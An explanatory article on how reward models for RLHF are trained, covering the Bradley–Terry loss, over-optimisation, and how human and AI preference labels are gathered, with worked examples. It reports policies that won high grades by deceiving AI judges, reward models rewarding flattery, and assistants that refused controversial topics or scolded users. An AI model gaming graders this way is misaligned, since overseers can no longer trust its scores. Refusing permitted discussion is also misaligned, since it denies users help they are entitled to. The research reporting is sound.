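# Training reward models on real preference data and in synthetic reward settings

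## What makes a reward model's training signal real or synthetic?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs. Developers train it to predict which outputs people, or some other judge, would prefer, and then use its scores to train the AI system. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It exists because many goals are hard to define. For example, nobody can write a formula for a good summary, but most readers can say which of two summaries they prefer.

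A reward model learns from a large set of comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better response. The label may come from paid people or another AI model, in which case there is no known correct answer to check it against. It may also come from a scoring function that the experimenter chose beforehand, which researchers call a synthetic setting. The experimenter can then score the finished system by exactly the standard that produced the labels. When the labels are people's opinions, the same check requires another round of paid judgments.

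### The training pipeline

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method on Atari video games and simulated robots. A reinforcement learning agent improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and it may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could score. They instead showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function to the answers and let the agent practise against that, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

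Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the same idea to a language model that summarises Reddit posts. Their version has three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. For each post, the researchers gathered summaries from the current model, from earlier models and from the post's own author. Labellers saw two at a time and picked the better one. The released dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons.
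2. Fit the reward model. The researchers took a language model that could already write summaries and added a small output layer that produces a single number. They then adjusted it until the numbers predicted the labellers' choices.
3. Optimise the policy. "Policy" is the usual name for the model in training. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely.

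The cycle can then repeat, with new comparisons between the improved policy's outputs. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that Lambert (2025) still updates, commercial training now has many more stages but includes the same sequence.

### From comparisons to scores

A labeller supplies a choice and the reward model supplies a number for each response, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

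P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess. The gap between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other, and the gap between two rewards estimates how likely a judge is to pick one response over the other.

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a labeller prefers A. The loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the label it received. It is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller picked A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller picked B. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons, and an unlikely label moves the scores more than a likely one. In this example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a size of 0.27 for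 a vote for A, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for a vote for B, which narrows it.

At a gap of 1, these forces balance when 73 labellers in 100 choose A and 27 choose B. The gap measures how reliably labellers would choose one response over the other, not necessarily how much better that response is, so a tiny improvement that everyone notices produces a large gap.

The reward model's prediction and loss depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 6.2 and 5.2 give the same prediction and loss as 1.2 and 0.2, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself, and researchers must set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, the loss alone also does not determine whether a response that scores 2 on one prompt is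 better than a response that scores 1 on another.

As the gap grows, the formula's predicted chance that a human judge picks the worse response falls towards zero, but people misclick and lose concentration however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the prediction in the worked case from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

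### Optimising against the scores

As the policy trains, its outputs drift from those it produced at the start. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift, and is zero when the two policies are identical. It can be estimated by sampling outputs from the trained policy and averaging the log ratio of each output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the initial one. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this log ratio from the reward. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

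Best-of-n sampling applies a reward model without changing the policy. The system draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The returned responses still follow a different distribution from ordinary ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence between the two distributions. It gives about 1.8 for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

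Both methods optimise a score that only approximates what the developer wants. Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation still raises the score but lowers quality by the target measure. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones from the same task. An over-optimised policy scores higher on new prompts too, but the score itself is flawed and may, for instance, reward long, confident answers that are unhelpful.

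To detect over-optimisation, a researcher has to measure the target as well as the score repeatedly during training. Whether this is practical depends on where the labels came from.

### Four sources of labels

| Source | What decides | Can it judge a new output? | Is it consistent? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Labellers' opinions, usually under written instructions | Yes, slowly | Only partly | Highest |
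| AI judge | A language model that follows a prompt | Yes, at once | Largely, but with systematic leanings | Very low |
| Gold reward model | A learned model that the experimenter treats as the truth | Yes, at once | Completely, if the higher score always wins | Computing time, once the model exists |
| Programmed reward | A rule in code, such as a game's score | Yes, within the task that the rule covers | Completely | Close to nothing |

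"People" can mean hired labellers or ordinary users of a website. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they judged good themselves, but they could not make enough comparisons on their own. They hired labellers, trained them to match the researchers' judgment, and monitored agreement throughout. Other datasets involve no labellers. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) began with pairs of stories posted on Reddit in answer to the same prompt, and counted the story with more votes as the preferred one.

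Votes of this kind cannot be collected for a story that nobody posted, so they can't be used to judge what a new policy writes. Raychev and colleagues therefore trained a large language model on the votes, froze it, and treated its preferences as the truth. This gold reward model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. In the experiments that followed, the remaining 21% no longer counted as mistakes, because the gold model's preferences had become the standard. The gold model can also be applied to any text, including text quite unlike the human stories it was trained on, but Raychev and colleagues warn that the 79% does not show its preferences to be reliable on such text.

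A program can label preferences in place of a human. Christiano and colleagues repeated their experiments with such a program, which they called a synthetic oracle. It looked up the reward each clip had earned in the underlying task and chose the clip with the higher reward. When both clips had earned nothing, as often happened in games where points are rare, it recorded a tie.

Human and AI preference labels differ most in the kind of error they contain. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while AI labels are low in noise and high in bias. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. Much of this disagreement is noise, which averages out over enough labels. An AI judge tends to repeat its judgments, including its errors. In *Judging the Judges* (2026),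 two people and five AI judges compared 30 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair written in plain prose and the other in markdown with headers, bullets and bold type. The people chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges chose it almost every time. The test was small, but the gap is wide, and more labels from the same judges would not close it.

Perfectly consistent labels also distort the data. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, however small the gap. A group of people would have split almost evenly on the close pairs, and under the Bradley–Terry loss that split trains the reward model to give the two responses similar scores. Without it, the reward models' predicted probabilities were miscalibrated, and Gao and colleagues had to rescale them afterwards.

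Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. The ratio was similar for a simpler task in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), spotting hate speech in TikTok comments, where a human label cost 8.3 cents and an AI label 0.1 cents. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that most studies of over-optimisation use a gold model instead of people for both labelling and evaluation, because human judgments are too expensive.

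### Two meanings of "synthetic"

The word "synthetic" has two easily confused uses in this field. Lambert uses it for data that AI models produced, which can include prompts, responses, labels or all of these. Gao and colleagues use it for an experimental set-up in which a reward function chosen by the experimenter replaces human judgment, so the experimenter knows the true reward. A dataset can be synthetic in either sense without the other.

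Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons are real preference data, even though many of the summaries were machine-written, because people chose between them and no function exists that could determine whether they chose correctly. Raychev and colleagues trained their smaller reward models on stories written entirely by people, but the setting is still synthetic because the gold model provided the labels and defines the right answer.

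The case most likely to mislead is a company that has an AI judge label pairs of AI-written replies and then trains a product on those labels. All of the data is synthetic in Lambert's sense. But the company wants replies that its customers will like, the judge's picks are only a cheap estimate of that, and no one can look up the correct label. When asking whether experimental findings carry over to practice, these comparisons therefore belong with the real preference data, even though no person took part. A setting is synthetic in the second sense when the source of the labels also defines success and can score whatever the finished policy writes. Programs that check answers, such as a test of whether a mathematical result is correct, can also meet that condition.

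### When one AI judge both labels and grades

An AI judge can move from one category to the other within a single experiment. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator in which 13 artificial annotators, made from several commercial language models with varied prompts, labelled the training comparisons. The same 13 then graded the finished policies by comparing each policy's responses with those of a fixed reference model. The annotators therefore served as a gold reward, because the policies' target was a known preference that the researchers could query at will, for $6 per thousand labels.

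Dubois and colleagues still wanted this reward to behave like human annotators. Their first attempt, a single prompt to the language model GPT-4, agreed with the annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66%). They rejected it because it lacked the variability of human annotators and training on its labels gave qualitatively different results from training on human labels, especially on over-optimisation. The final version randomly flips a quarter of the labels for training but none for grading. A synthetic setting can therefore have noisy labels, as long as the reward behind them is known. The researchers' stated aim was to compare training methods rather than to produce a good model. To test the simulator, they also ran the methods with human labels and human graders.

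Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as their "gold-standard" judge for both training and evaluation. They trained smaller judges on its 0-to-9 scores of responses, trained policies against those smaller judges, and then had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies. Some policies earned very high grades with responses that worked by deceiving AI judges. Those policies succeeded if the gold judge's grade defines quality, but they failed badly if the grade is an estimate of what a human reader would think. That failure can't be detected from the grade alone.

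Such grades can also mislead without deception. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that AI judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model with which it shares an inheritance relationship, or from another model in its family. The paper treats this as contamination, which it is for a developer who wants to know what users will think, because part of the grade reflects the model's relationship to the judge. In a gold-reward experiment, however, closeness to the judge is what the experimenter set out to measure. The set-up is therefore synthetic when the claim is that a training method brings policies closer to the judge's preferences. If the claim is instead that people will prefer the result, the judge is another fallible labeller, and the evidence has to come from a source other than the judge and the models related to it.

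## How are human preference datasets built?

Researchers who build a human preference dataset decide where the prompts and responses come from, who judges them and how, which answers to discard, and which comparisons to set aside for testing. Each decision affects what a reward model trained on the data learns to score highly.

### One comparison from prompt to training record

The following example is invented, but it follows the procedure that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used at the chipmaker Nvidia to build *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of 40,476 comparisons.

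1. A user asks a chatbot, "Can I freeze cooked rice?", and the conversation ends up in a public collection. The researchers sample the question from there.
2. Two different language models answer it. Response 1 is a 300-word guide with headings. Response 2 says in two sentences that you can, if you cool the rice quickly and eat it within a month.
3. Four annotators, working separately, place the pair on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better) and justify their choice in a sentence or two. The scale has no zero, so they can't call it a draw. They answer −2, 1, 2 and 2.
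4. The researchers keep the three answers that agree most closely (1, 2 and 2), average them to 1.67 and round to 2. If those three had spanned more than two points, they would have thrown the comparison out.
5. The training record contains the question, Response 2 as the chosen response, Response 1 as the rejected one, and a strength of 2.

That record omits the vote of the annotator who preferred the long guide. If the researchers had instead entered all four votes as separate comparisons, three for Response 2 and one for Response 1, the Bradley–Terry loss for this pair alone would be lowest when Response 2 scored 1.1 higher than Response 1. At that gap, the predicted chance of a vote for Response 2 is 75%. With a single label for Response 2, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes.

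Other datasets differ from this one at almost every step. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the comparisons Anthropic collected, now known as HH-RLHF. Stanford researchers derived the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) from votes on Reddit. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025), Nvidia researchers had annotators both rate responses one at a time and choose between them. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses MultiPref, which has four separate judgments of every pair.

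| Dataset | Comparisons | Source of prompts | Source of responses | Who judged each pair | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | About 162,000 | Live chats by paid workers | Anthropic's models | The worker in the chat | A choice |
| SHP | 385,563 | Reddit posts | Reddit comments | Reddit users | Votes for and against each comment |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 after filtering | Chats shared by users | Language models | Usually 3–5 hired annotators | Ratings, then a choice with its strength |
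| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476, including draws after averaging | Chats shared by users | 17 language models | 3–5 hired annotators, many of them specialists | A choice with its strength |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | Mostly real user requests | Language models | Two experts and two crowd workers | A clear or slight preference, or a tie |

### Choosing prompts

Bai and colleagues let their workers type whatever they liked in a chat, rather than giving them a list of prompts. At every turn, the workers received two responses and picked one. The chosen response became part of the conversation, and they wrote their next message in reply to it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, and the prompt for each was the whole conversation up to that point.

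The workers had one of two tasks. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. Others did "red-teaming", which meant trying to provoke harmful responses, such as advice on robbing a bank. They picked the *more* harmful response, which counted as the worse one in training. A reward model trained on only one task did much worse than chance on the other, so it had learned a preference that the other task reverses. Training on both tasks solved this.

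The response a worker picked continued the conversation, so helpful chats tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming chats got worse. Bai and colleagues wanted to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but judged this design a poor way to teach good behaviour. They advised anyone training a harmless model to have workers pick the better response instead of the worse one.

The subjects covered in the training data also limit a reward model. The Stanford researchers took posts from 18 Reddit forums, on topics from baking to legal advice, and warn that a model trained on one forum does badly on an unrelated one. For instance, a model trained to predict which cooking answers people like is bad at predicting which answers about cars they like.

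However, a reward model can sometimes judge responses to kinds of prompts that its preference data leaves out. Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses from HelpSteer3-Preference, but their main reward models still got 90–94% of the safety questions right on the reward model benchmark RM-Bench. They built these reward models from a language model that Meta had trained to follow instructions, and it had probably learned to recognise unsafe responses before it was trained on their comparisons.

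### Sampling and pairing responses

A reward model has to score whatever the policy writes during training, so it helps if the comparisons contain responses of that kind and quality. For this reason, Bai and colleagues collected their data in three batches. The first had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons between responses from an initial model. The second had 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons between responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, usually from 16 candidates, using a reward model trained on the first batch. The third had 22,000 helpfulness comparisons between responses from policies that they retrained roughly every week for five weeks.

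The later batches contained more good responses, which are harder to judge. Bai and colleagues' reward models agreed with the workers less often on pairs in which both responses scored highly. The researchers give three reasons: telling good responses apart takes more skill, the data contains fewer good responses, and two good responses usually differ less than two random ones.

Reward models can also misjudge responses from an unfamiliar source. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a question about how US presidential elections work. One response was an admission of not knowing the answer, and the other was a fluent explanation with several wrong numbers. The reward model scored the wrong explanation much higher. The researchers had written that explanation, and they suggest it may have scored well because the training data contained only text written by models.

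Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, also affects the pairs. If both responses come from one model, the temperature has to be above zero or they will be identical. Raising it makes them differ more, giving annotators more to choose between, but it also produces faulty text that the finished policy might never write.

Using two different models avoids identical responses. The 17 models used for HelpSteer3-Preference ranged from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Wang and colleagues used only models whose licences allowed commercial use, and they replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns in the conversations they borrowed. A developer who trains a different policy on this data therefore faces distribution shift, meaning that the reward model must score responses unlike those it learned from.

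Pairing responses from a stronger and a weaker model carries another risk. If the stronger model also writes longer responses, a reward model can predict the labels from length alone. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) call such features shortcuts in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, and their examples include length, an agreeable tone and flattery of the user's opinions. A reward model that relies on a shortcut does well on test data from the same source but fails where the feature no longer correlates with quality.

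HelpSteer3 shows how much sensitivity to response length can vary between reward models trained on different parts of one dataset. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English comparisons and another on the multilingual ones, from the same starting model. They tested both on pairs in which one response was correct and the other contained a planted error. When both responses were concise, each reward model picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the faulty response was longer, accuracy fell to 60% for the English model and 78% for the multilingual model. The two sets of comparisons differ in prompts, languages and annotators, so we can't tell from this test which difference made the English model much more sensitive to length.

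The order in which annotators see the responses matters less. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. A standard reward model scores each response separately, without their order as input, so it cannot learn this bias, although a few labels will be wrong because of it.

### Selecting and instructing annotators

Bai and colleagues recruited most of their workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Early on, about 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers kept workers who wrote varied and sophisticated messages, expecting them to judge responses well too. They did not select workers for agreement with the researchers' own choices. They later measured this agreement at about 63%, compared with 77% in Stiennon and colleagues' more closely supervised summarisation project.

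They also let workers decide what "helpful" meant, telling them only that lying isn't helpful. But the workers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on those choices may learn to score a response with an invented link above one with no link.

More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions annotated Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, following detailed guidelines. They worked through Scale AI, a data-labelling firm, and Translated, a translation company. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, those who judged code needed experience as software engineers, and those who judged languages other than English had to be fluent in them. All annotators could search the internet but could not use a language model.

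Detailed instructions affect which responses annotators prefer, sometimes in ways that lower a reward model's benchmark score. Wang and colleagues told the software engineers to consider whether code had enough explanatory comments and followed accepted style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on the engineers' 8,857 comparisons picked the right solution to 55% of the coding questions in the JudgeBench benchmark, compared with 67% for one trained on 4,918 science comparisons. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions explain the lower score, because JudgeBench measures only correctness. A reward model that favours readable code may still be more useful to a software company.

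The company that supplies the annotators might also affect the answers. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators gave mostly firm verdicts ("better") on the English comparisons, while the verdicts of Translated's annotators on the multilingual ones clustered around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, which was collected when people asked chatbots for simpler things. Neither explanation fits every case, since verdicts in HelpSteer2-Preference also cluster in the middle although Scale AI supplied the annotators, and the coding prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference drew firm verdicts although they too came from ShareGPT.

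### Ratings or choices?

An annotator can rate each response separately or choose between two. Ratings on a five-point scale are coarse, so two responses may both deserve a 3 even though one is slightly better. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators first rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose between the two responses. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the strength of preference (0.90), but annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

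Ratings and choices lead to different reward models. Developers use ratings to train a regression model, minimising the squared error between the model's score and the annotators' rating. The scores follow the annotators' scale, which in Wang and colleagues' work runs from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (perfectly helpful), so a developer can discard every response below a fixed score. Choices are used to train a Bradley–Terry model, whose scores are only relative and so do not allow such a cutoff. The best Bradley–Terry model in HelpSteer2-Preference gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard test.

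Choices also need some way to use the strength of a preference. Let d be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, let m be the strength from 1 to 3, and let σ be the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a gap into a probability. Wang and colleagues compared three losses:

- Plain: −ln σ(d)
- Margin: −ln σ(d − m)
- Scaled: −m ln σ(d)

In the rice example, m is 2. If the reward model scores Response 2 ahead by 1 point, the plain loss is 0.31. The margin loss is 1.31, because subtracting m turns the 1-point lead into a 1-point deficit. The scaled loss is 0.63, the same as if the comparison appeared twice in the data.

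On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test comparisons, the plain and margin versions of Bradley–Terry both scored 91.5, the scaled version scored 92.7, and regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. A scaled Bradley–Terry model that started from the regression model reached 93.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of format matters little as long as training uses all the information that annotators gave. The 0.3-point gap between regression and the scaled version is too small to favour either method. The 1.2-point gap between the plain and scaled versions is better evidence that preference strength is worth recording, but it comes from a single benchmark. The Nvidia group stopped using RewardBench in its work on HelpSteer3-Preference because leading models were scoring close to the maximum and formatting gave away the answers to some questions.

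Converting one format into the other after collection works less well. Wang and colleagues converted ratings into choices by subtracting one response's rating from the other's, but Bradley–Terry models trained on these choices gave lacklustre results. They think people apply different standards when they rate a response alone than when they compare two.

Response times can also indicate how strong a preference is, without annotators having to report it. People often decide faster when their preference is strong, but some people answer everything quickly, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare response times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers. In simulations, their method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% as much data. Their experiments with language models used agreement between annotators to indicate strength instead, so the evidence for response times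 so far comes only from simulations.

### Combining judgments and removing doubtful ones

Bai and colleagues let workers rate how strong each preference was, removed the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia removed much more from HelpSteer2-Preference. They excluded 10% of tasks because even the three annotators closest to each other disagreed too much. They also dropped 22% of the remaining pairs from training because the average preference rounded to zero, as it does for answers of −1, −1 and 1.

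They report a large gain in reliability, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa rose from 0.49 for the raw answers to 0.84 after they removed outliers and tasks with widely split answers, and to 0.88 without the zeros. But removing disagreements necessarily raises agreement, so these figures do not show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

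Evidence from trained reward models is more persuasive. Models trained on HH-RLHF scored below 60% on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. The same starting model scored above 80% after training on the ratings in HelpSteer2, a far smaller dataset. Careful labelling is one plausible reason, but HelpSteer2's prompts and responses were also newer and better. SHP allows a cleaner test because only the selection of pairs changes. The Stanford researchers trained a model only on pairs where one comment had at least twice the score of the other, with at most five pairs from any post. It was more accurate than a model trained on all the pairs, except on test pairs with very lopsided scores, where the two were about equally accurate.

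The case for filtering depends on disagreement being mostly error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone had only a slight preference or none. The researchers read samples of these pairs and found that length was a factor in about 40% and an ambiguous prompt in about 20%. Factual errors and other faults played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

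Collecting more labels does not resolve such disagreement. If half of all readers want the short answer about rice and half want the guide, a thousand more annotators will still split about evenly. A majority vote records whichever side happened to have more annotators, and a filter removes the pair, so either way the reward model's training data doesn't show that readers differ.

Keeping every vote did not work well for Zhang and colleagues, who trained reward models on MultiPref with majority labels and again with all the individual ones. With majority labels, the model gave its preferred response an average 79% chance of winning where annotators agreed, and 66% where most had called a tie. With all the labels, these figures fell to 67% and 58%, but the model still treated pairs that divided annotators much like pairs on which they agreed. A reward model that predicts a range of scores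 for each response, instead of a single number, was better at recognising the divided pairs.

### Setting test data aside

Researchers keep some comparisons out of training to check the reward model. Bai and colleagues usually held back 5%. They also split the data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, so they could train a policy against one and score it with the other to see whether the policy's gains were specific to the first reward model.

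A random split is misleading when prompts or responses recur. The Stanford researchers collected up to 50 comments on each Reddit post, which can produce up to 1,225 pairs, with each comment in up to 49 of them. If some of those pairs went into training and others into the test set, a reward model could do well on the test by memorizing which comments are usually preferred. The researchers therefore assigned whole posts to training (90%), validation (5%) or testing (5%). The repetition can still cause overfitting during training, so they recommend limiting the number of pairs from each post.

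### Why votes differ from judgments

A comment's score on Reddit is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. A higher score does not by itself show that readers preferred the comment, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes and more people see them. The Stanford researchers therefore include a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. Suppose one comment is posted at 9:00 and reaches 40 points, and another is posted at 11:00 and reaches 90. The second scored higher despite having less time, so it counts as preferred. If it had reached only 30, the researchers would leave out the pair, since the first comment's lead might be due to its extra two hours.

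This rule removes one distortion, but the labels still differ from the answers of hired annotators. Each voter reacted to one comment at a time and may not have read the other, let alone compared the two. Different people may also have voted on each comment. Scores are public, and a high score attracts more votes. The Stanford researchers warn that the result may not match how the same users would have voted independently.

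Reddit users also vote without instructions. The researchers picked forums where they expected people to reward helpfulness, but voters there can still upvote a joke, and the winning comment is not necessarily more accurate. The researchers note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. However, a score can reflect the reactions of hundreds of readers, and no paid project could afford that many judgments for 385,000 pairs.

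As a side effect of the selection rule, the preferred comment is always the later one. A reward model can't see when a comment was posted, but it could learn from phrases that suggest a comment came later, such as a reference to what others have already said. It could also learn from length. *Data Checklist* (2024) found that much of the information a model could use in SHP did not depend on length, but some of it was available only from the relative lengths of the two comments.

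Votes have an advantage over a single choice because the margin is known. *VPO* (2024) uses the two scores to calculate a target probability for each pair, so a narrow win trains the model differently from a large one.

### Comparisons from chatbot users

ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses to the same question and asks which is better. These users know what they wanted, while hired annotators have to guess, and their choices cost the company almost nothing to collect. But users have no reason to take care, and many will click on either response just to continue. Because they bring their own questions, the company can't catch careless users the way it catches careless annotators, by slipping in questions with known answers or repeating earlier ones.

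Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two responses with models of unequal strength. Careful users will choose the stronger model's response more often than not, while careless ones will choose it about half the time. Let μ be the share of comparisons that the stronger model would win if everyone paid full attention, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. The chance that this user picks the stronger model is then

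1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If μ = 0.74 and each user makes 50 comparisons, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model about 37 times, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 would pick it about 27 times. Chance moves either count by three or four, so the two kinds of user overlap a little but can mostly be told apart. If the models were equally good, both kinds of user would average 25, and their counts could not be used to distinguish them.

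The company doesn't know in advance how many users are careless. Cai and Li estimate this with expectation–maximisation, which starts from a guess about how attentiveness is distributed among users, estimates each user's level from their picks, revises the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The method uses only the record of picks, not the text of the questions or responses. The company can then discard the labels of the least attentive users.

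Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. They used an existing reward model's preferences to represent those of an attentive person. Simulated users followed these preferences or chose at random, depending on their attentiveness. The researchers kept the top 80% of users and trained a policy directly on their comparisons, without a separate reward model. The table gives the trained policy's win rate against its starting version.

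| Stronger model's win share (μ) | All users | Top 80% by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering recovered more than half of the possible gain when the two responses came from different models, but none when they came from the same model. A large gap between the models makes careless users easy to spot, but Cai and Li warn that the losing responses can then be too weak for the policy to learn much from them.

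Cai and Li did not test their method with real users, who could undermine its main assumption that μ is the same for everyone. Under this assumption, a person who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers looks just like someone who clicks at random. Zhang and colleagues found that people often disagree about length, so this kind of filter could remove a real minority preference along with the careless clicks. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their questions into account.

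The company must also know μ, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 and μ = 1 both pick the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li propose having experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. With 30 labels and a true value of 0.74, the estimate would have a standard error of 8 percentage points, large enough to make careful and careless users hard to tell apart.

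### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues report that standards for general-purpose datasets have risen steadily. The first ones, such as HH-RLHF, relied on crowd workers or volunteers and on models that were weak by 2025 standards. Some later projects replaced the annotators with GPT-4, while Nvidia kept human annotators and added training, entry tests and manual checks. HelpSteer2-Preference then added several judgments per pair and strict filtering, and HelpSteer3-Preference added specialist annotators, 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages other than English. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, although they had the strongest language models.

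Researchers are also asking annotators for more than a choice. For *SP-Rank* (2026), 1,152 participants ranked four or five items and then predicted how other participants would rank them. The items were countries, films and paintings rather than chatbot responses, so the dataset can't be used directly to train a chatbot's reward model. Asking annotators to predict other people's preferences could still help with chatbot responses, because an annotator who prefers the long guide on freezing rice may know that most people won't.

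Researchers still use older datasets alongside newer ones. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) took comparisons from four of SHP's forums and kept Stanford's original split between training and test posts. It evaluated the results with SteamSHP, a reward model that Stanford had trained partly on SHP, so any quirk of Reddit voting could affect both the training labels and the evaluation scores.

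## What changes when AI models supply the labels?

A developer can replace annotators with an AI judge without changing the rest of the training pipeline. The labels cost much less, and the developer can redo all of them after rewriting the instructions. An AI judge can also attach a probability to each choice. Its main drawback is that it tends to repeat its mistakes.

### From principles to labels

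Crowd workers at Anthropic had favoured evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant trained on their labels often refused to discuss controversial subjects. To address this, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with those of a language model, which applied 16 written principles to choose the less harmful of two responses. One principle favours the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

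For each comparison, the model received the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and two responses marked (A) and (B). The prompt ended where the answer would go. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so the researchers took the probabilities of (A) and (B) and rescaled them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, for example, become 0.75 and 0.25.

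A soft label records the probability that the AI labeler assigns to each response, whereas a hard label records only the winner. In training, a soft label of 0.75 for A has the same effect as three annotators choosing A and one choosing B. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones, which they attribute to good calibration. Choices made with 75% confidence were right roughly 75% of the time.

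Letting the model reason in writing first made its choices more accurate but its probabilities too extreme. The reasoning usually ended by naming one response, so the label came out near 0% or 100%. The researchers clamped these labels to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the target score gap in training to at most 0.41. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

Training for too long still caused problems. Some policies scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

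The final reward model learned from 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled ones for helpfulness. Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels. However, the researchers had told these workers to mark down evasive responses, and had not told the annotators who supplied the human labels to do the same. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions rather than from using AI labels.

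### Testing AI labels against human ones

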